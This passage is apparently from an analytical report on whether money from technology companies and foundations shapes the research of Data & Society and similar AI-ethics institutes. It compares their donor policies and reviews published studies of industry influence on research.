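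But AI Now's published wording does not mention money from intermediaries or from foundations with technology fortunes. When AI Now was based at New York University, it received a grant from the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, which held mostly technology wealth and also supported Data & Society. Etulain and colleagues recorded that Google offices hosted viewing parties for AI Now's 2017 symposium. The grant and the viewing parties came before AI Now became independent in mid-2022, but a ban on corporate donors would still not clearly exclude the fund.

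Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after Google forced her out as co-leader of its ethical AI team. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) promised research "free from Big Tech's pervasive influence". However, the page that sets out DAIR's principles contains no funding rule, and DAIR seems to have no written ban on company money elsewhere.

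DAIR's first funders were Ford, MacArthur, Open Society and the Kapor Center, which the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor helped to found. The first three also fund Data & Society. Ford Foundation's *General Support* records $1.25 million for DAIR in April 2025, and MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* records another $800,000 that year.

In Communications of the ACM's *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI*, an interviewer asked Gebru how DAIR dealt with foundations that technology executives support or even lead. She replied that most of its grants were unrestricted, but that she did not know how long this would last and did not want to start catering to funders. In DAIR's *Second Year Anniversary*, she worried that a funder might drop the institute over a stance it took, which would put everyone's job at risk, so she wanted to find other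 sources of revenue. Her colleagues Baker and Hanna called for more investment in organisations free from corporate profit motives in *AI Ethics Are in Danger. Funding Independent Research Could Help*.

A written policy can also restrict what donors may do, whether they are foundations or companies. Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Our Contributions Policy* (2020) denies funders any control over the institute's programmes, events or publications and requires every funding agreement to reflect this. Readers would need to see the agreements to check that they do. Data & Society could combine this approach with AI Now's by banning company gifts and publishing the conditions attached to its larger grants.

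A ban on direct company gifts would cost Data & Society almost nothing, since its list shows none after 2018. Extending the ban to company-funded labs would have cost it at most $60,000, from the IBM-linked lab. The institute spends about 11 cents on fundraising for each dollar of contributions, so replacing that grant might have taken roughly $6,500 in extra fundraising, or somewhat more if the easiest donors had already given.

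A ban on money from technology fortunes would cost the institute far more. Six of the 23 supporters in its latest annual report are tech-wealth foundations. They include Hewlett, Packard, Omidyar Network and Siegel, which made four of the eight grants due to end in 2026. Turning down renewals of those grants would leave the institute more dependent on Ford, MacArthur, Knight and its other remaining donors.

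## Does tech money bias research, and does the evidence apply to Data & Society?

In December 2019 Rodrigo Ochigame accused technology companies, in The Intercept article *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*, of promoting academic work on "ethical AI" to head off restrictive laws. Ochigame, who had left a graduate research post at the MIT Media Lab that August, named Data & Society among the organisations that had taken the industry's money.

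### Ochigame's accusation

A government can leave companies to follow voluntary principles, require technical fixes that cost them little, or restrict a technology outright. Ochigame argued that companies usually accept principles or fixes and oppose restrictions, so research that treats a harm as a technical flaw helps them even when the researchers are sincere. In 2019, for example, four cities passed strict bans on facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a milder law that would require tests for bias.

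Ochigame's best evidence comes from the Partnership on AI, the industry-backed nonprofit that gave Data & Society money in 2018. In November of that year, the partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on a California bill that expanded the use of software to score defendants' risk before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed such scores altogether, and one of them complained that the draft treated the issue as a technical problem that better data could solve. Ochigame acknowledged that none of the partnership's major companies sold these tools, which makes the evidence of a commercial motive weaker.

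The article mentions Data & Society in a single sentence, describing it as "directed by a Microsoft researcher and initially funded by a Microsoft grant". Microsoft did provide the founding grant, but its funding had ended in 2017. "Directed" is only partly right, since boyd chaired the board while Haven ran the institute as executive director. Ochigame also lists the institute among those that took industry money after MIT and Harvard set the example with their AI ethics fund, which began in 2017. Microsoft made its founding gift in 2013, so the institute can hardly have been a product of that campaign.

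The worry remains despite these errors, because a Microsoft employee did preside over the board. But Ochigame cited no Data & Society report that favoured the industry, and no case of Microsoft interfering with a report.

Ochigame also reported that David Siegel had suggested to the Media Lab's director, Joichi Ito, that search and social media companies regulate themselves through a body modelled on the one that polices Wall Street brokers. Siegel's family endowment has supported Data & Society since 2017, though Ochigame did not make that connection. So at least one of the institute's funders favoured the kind of light regulation that Ochigame was criticising, but there is no sign that Siegel pressed this view on the institute.

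Data & Society does not appear to have replied publicly. Its gift acceptance policy took effect a month later, but the institute had probably been working on it for longer. boyd had criticised the industry's enthusiasm for ethics several months before Ochigame's article appeared, in *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019), which called ethics "arguably the hottest product in Silicon Valley's hype cycle".

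### Money from a Facebook settlement

*Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022) later brought Ochigame's article to an academic audience by reprinting it. Goldenfein and Mann, who co-wrote the collection's introduction, also published a study that year of the money that goes from technology companies to digital rights groups.

Goldenfein and Mann looked at class-action settlements as well as gifts. When a company settles a lawsuit on behalf of millions of users, each person's share may be too small to be worth paying out, so a court can approve giving the money to charities instead. The Digital Trust Foundation distributed money from one such settlement, over Beacon, a Facebook programme that disclosed what users did on other websites. Goldenfein and Mann report that the foundation gave nearly $840,000 to Data & Society, $200,000 to the Center for Democracy and Technology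 and $100,000 to the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

Data & Society lists the Digital Trust Foundation as a funder under 2015 and 2019, but gives no amounts and doesn't mention Facebook. The sum is at least 14 times what the IBM-linked lab could have paid. It seems to be the largest known amount the institute has received from a technology company, directly or indirectly, although Microsoft's gifts may have been larger.

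Settlement money gives a company less leverage than a grant. Once the court has approved the deal, the company owes the money and cannot threaten to withhold the next instalment. The company can still benefit if the money goes to mild critics. However, Data & Society criticised Facebook's parent company, Meta, over AI scams in 2025.

Goldenfein and Mann also claimed that the institute did not disclose who gave it $6.6 million in 2019. The funder list includes 14 named donors and one anonymous donor for that year. InfluenceWatch cites a version of the list from December 2021, so the names, though not the amounts, were public before their article came out.

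### How can funders shape research without dictating results?

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can influence a field by funding honest researchers whose methods or opinions already suit it, without interfering in their work. The money helps those researchers publish and win promotion, so their approach spreads. In heart medicine, for example, drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to find anti-arrhythmic drugs safe and effective, and many of those scientists became prominent in the field.

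Microsoft's founding gift to Data & Society could fit this pattern. The institute was led by boyd, a researcher Microsoft had employed since 2009 and whose opinions it must have known well. We can't tell from the gift whether the company backed her because it expected her to be a gentle critic or simply because it thought she was good.

Funders can also steer researchers toward convenient subjects. Coca-Cola has paid for extensive research on the link between a sedentary life and obesity, which is real but does not involve sugar. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see a parallel in research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage people from sharing false posts. Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted such studies, which direct attention to users' behaviour rather than the design of the platforms.

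Social media companies have a further advantage because they control data that researchers need. X told some researchers to delete all the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. Academics who joined a Meta data-sharing programme waited almost two years for a dataset. After publishing several papers, they discovered that it lacked nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Researchers who depend on a company's data may also censor themselves, because they risk losing their official access if they publish work based on data they collected without the company's permission.

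Academics may lack relevant information even when they collaborate closely with a company. While academics were working with Meta on studies of the 2020 US election, the company introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content without telling readers of the resulting papers. *Reply to González-Bailón et al.*, part of a published dispute over these collaborations, argues in its abstract that such changes raise "fundamental questions" about whether the data were reliable.

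Data & Society is much less exposed to this kind of control. In 2025 its researchers worked with communities in Atlanta, Pennsylvania, Virginia and California to find out how AI was affecting them, and no company controls access to those communities.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compared tech companies' funding of universities with that of tobacco companies. It identified four aims behind the tobacco companies' spending: to look responsible, to influence universities' decisions, to shape researchers' questions and to find academics who could speak for the industry. By 1986 the tobacco industry's research council boasted of more than $130 million in grants and nearly 2,600 papers, but most of the money had gone to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking.

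Abdalla and Abdalla did not claim that technology companies had the same intentions as tobacco companies. Tobacco companies' motives became clear only when lawsuits forced them to release documents, and nothing comparable has happened to the technology industry. The researchers also conceded that harm from an algorithm is harder to establish than a death from smoking.

"The Grey Hoodie Project" found that at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto, 19 of the 33 computer scientists (58%) who had published on AI ethics and whose funding could be determined had received money directly from a large technology company at some point. The proportion was the same for all faculty working on AI (48 of 83), so these figures don't suggest that the companies singled out the ethicists.

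### A study of 295 papers

The best recent measurement covers social media research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) collected 295 papers by 1,210 authors from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They checked whether each author had received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, worked there, or collaborated with the companies' staff. They counted a paper as having a disclosable tie if at least one author had such a link within the period set by the journal's rules, which ranges from three years at *Nature* to five at *Science*.

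They found disclosable ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% showed any link to industry in the published text. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Only 21% of authors had any ties, and a tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the years of industry support and collaboration.

The researchers also sorted the papers into five topics by the sources they cited, to test whether industry ties were more common in some subjects than others. Ties were unusually common in work on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in work on the dynamics of the platforms. The other three topics, including mental health, showed no clear difference. This pattern could arise because companies prefer research on users to research on products, or because researchers who study misinformation need more help from the companies.

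Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations. They did not test whether papers with industry ties reached friendlier conclusions than independent papers on the same question. Such a difference would have been much stronger evidence of bias.

The 49% also includes ties other than funding. Collaboration was the most common kind, and a paper counted if even one of its authors had a tie. But the researchers missed a lot of funding. When they checked journal editors' CVs, public records had shown only 14% of the years in which companies had funded those editors. The true share of papers with a tie is therefore probably higher than 49%, but the share with biased findings is unknown.

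Outsiders cannot easily check the work, because the team withheld its data and code to protect the people in the data. Two of the four authors disclosed that their research centre has received money and cloud-computing credits from Microsoft. There seems to be no published reply to the study.

Researchers have good reasons to work with tech companies despite these risks. The companies hold data that nobody else has, only they can run experiments across a whole platform, and they can put academic findings into practice. If every university researcher refused to cooperate, these questions would be left to the companies' own staff, who have far more money. The US government spent $267 million on misinformation research in four years. Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024 alone, although most of that had nothing to do with social harm.

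For these reasons Bak-Coleman and colleagues reject a complete separation between industry and academia and want stricter disclosure, ethical review and legal rights to data. Abdalla and Abdalla think disclosure only reveals that a problem exists. They would cut most of the financial relationships and use legislation to open up the companies' systems. Data & Society can follow this stricter advice more easily than most, because much of its research does not need the companies' data.

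### Does the evidence apply to Data & Society?

The evidence applies to Data & Society only indirectly. The 2026 study counted individual authors' industry ties in seven journals, but Data & Society publishes much of its work as its own reports and policy briefs. Nobody appears to have measured whether those reports became more or less critical as the institute's funding changed.

The journals' time limits still roughly indicate how long a grant should concern readers. If an author had received money from Microsoft in 2017, it would have stopped counting in 2020 under *Nature*'s rule and in 2022 under *Science*'s. By either standard, Microsoft's grants to Data & Society are too old to matter now.

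boyd's job would have counted for longer. The study treats co-writing a paper with a company's employee as a tie, so Metcalf and Moss would have acquired one to Microsoft by writing *Owning Ethics* with her. Their article is about the way Silicon Valley turns ethics to its own purposes. A tie of this kind is a reason to read a paper carefully, but it cannot tell the reader which side the paper takes.

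The institute's recent work gives more direct evidence. Its 2025 policy brief opposing the data centre boom conflicts with the interests of Microsoft, one of the largest builders of data centres, and of several other technology companies. A report criticising Microsoft by name would be a better test, but prominent examples are hard to find, as are prominent reports about the foundations that provide most of the institute's funding.

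Examples like these can disprove the accusation that technology money bought the institute's silence, but they can't rule out subtler influence, because outsiders can't see the projects that researchers dropped or never proposed. Some criticism can also be useful to a company. Abdalla and Abdalla cite a conference at which Google included a "token Google critic" for the appearance of balance, and Ochigame watched Ito raise moral concerns with executives in a friendly way while asking them for money.

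A fairer test would be to sort all of the institute's reports by whether they blame users or products, then compare those from the Microsoft years with later ones. The emphasis may have shifted. One of its best-known reports from 2017 was about media manipulation, which puts much of the blame on the people who post, while its 2025 work is mostly about companies and their infrastructure. But the Cambridge Analytica scandal turned much of the field against the industry in 2018, so any shift may not be due to the loss of Microsoft's money.

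### Do left-leaning foundations set the agenda?

Critics of the tech industry also face objections to their funding. Google has dismissed research by the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, because the funding came from Oracle, which has an interest in hurting Google. InfluenceWatch, a conservative site, insinuates something similar about Data & Society. It calls the institute left-of-centre, accuses it of blaming misinformation almost entirely on the far right, and lists the "left-leaning" foundations that support it. It uses "left-leaning" loosely, since the list includes the American Council of Learned Societies, a federation of scholarly associations.

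InfluenceWatch does not show that a foundation chose a topic or changed a finding. A MacArthur Foundation award would support its case better. The foundation paid the institute to help implement the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of policy principles that the Biden White House published in 2022. But the institute may well have proposed the work itself, and MacArthur and Hewlett have also given it large sums to spend as it likes.

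Even money without conditions can affect what a nonprofit does. OpenGlobalRights' *Unpacking funder influence over digital rights nonprofits* describes a 2023 workshop at which 30 people from nonprofits, funders and universities discussed the problem. The organisers distinguished autonomy, where a nonprofit makes decisions without pressure from a funder, from dependence, where the funder's choices end up determining the nonprofit's. If a foundation loses interest in a subject, its grantees may feel they have to drop it too, even if nobody asks them to. Participants put their own autonomy at around the middle of the scale. This is a small group's assessment of itself, and because participants had some reason to overstate their independence, the rating may be too high.

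Data & Society goes much further, saying it selects projects and decides what to publish "without political or financial influence". This is hard to believe about its choice of projects, given that it receives gifts restricted to labour, climate and health research. The claim is more plausible for its findings, and no evidence has emerged that a foundation altered one.

Foundations, like companies, probably influence research more by choosing whom to fund than by pressuring the researchers they fund. Foundations that distrust the technology industry will look for researchers who share their view, and those researchers can then write what they believe. Research on industry influence also has sympathetic backers. The Knight Foundation, one of Data & Society's largest donors, helped support the 2025 essay by Bak-Coleman and colleagues.

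Ochigame questioned whether the companies the institute studies have any influence over it. InfluenceWatch raises doubts about its independence from its funders, whoever they are, and about its neutrality. Neutrality is a separate issue, because an institute can be independent of both companies and donors and still begin with a firm opinion about who is in the wrong.

Data & Society's stated goal is to shift power away from the technology industry, so it does not present itself as neutral. It can still do careful research, but that goal gives it a reason to prefer some results to others, regardless of who funds it. The best reassurance would be a finding that its staff and funders did not want. Its highlights for 2025 are mostly critical of the industry, although it also worked with officials in Colorado and California to assess where AI helps communities and where it harms them.
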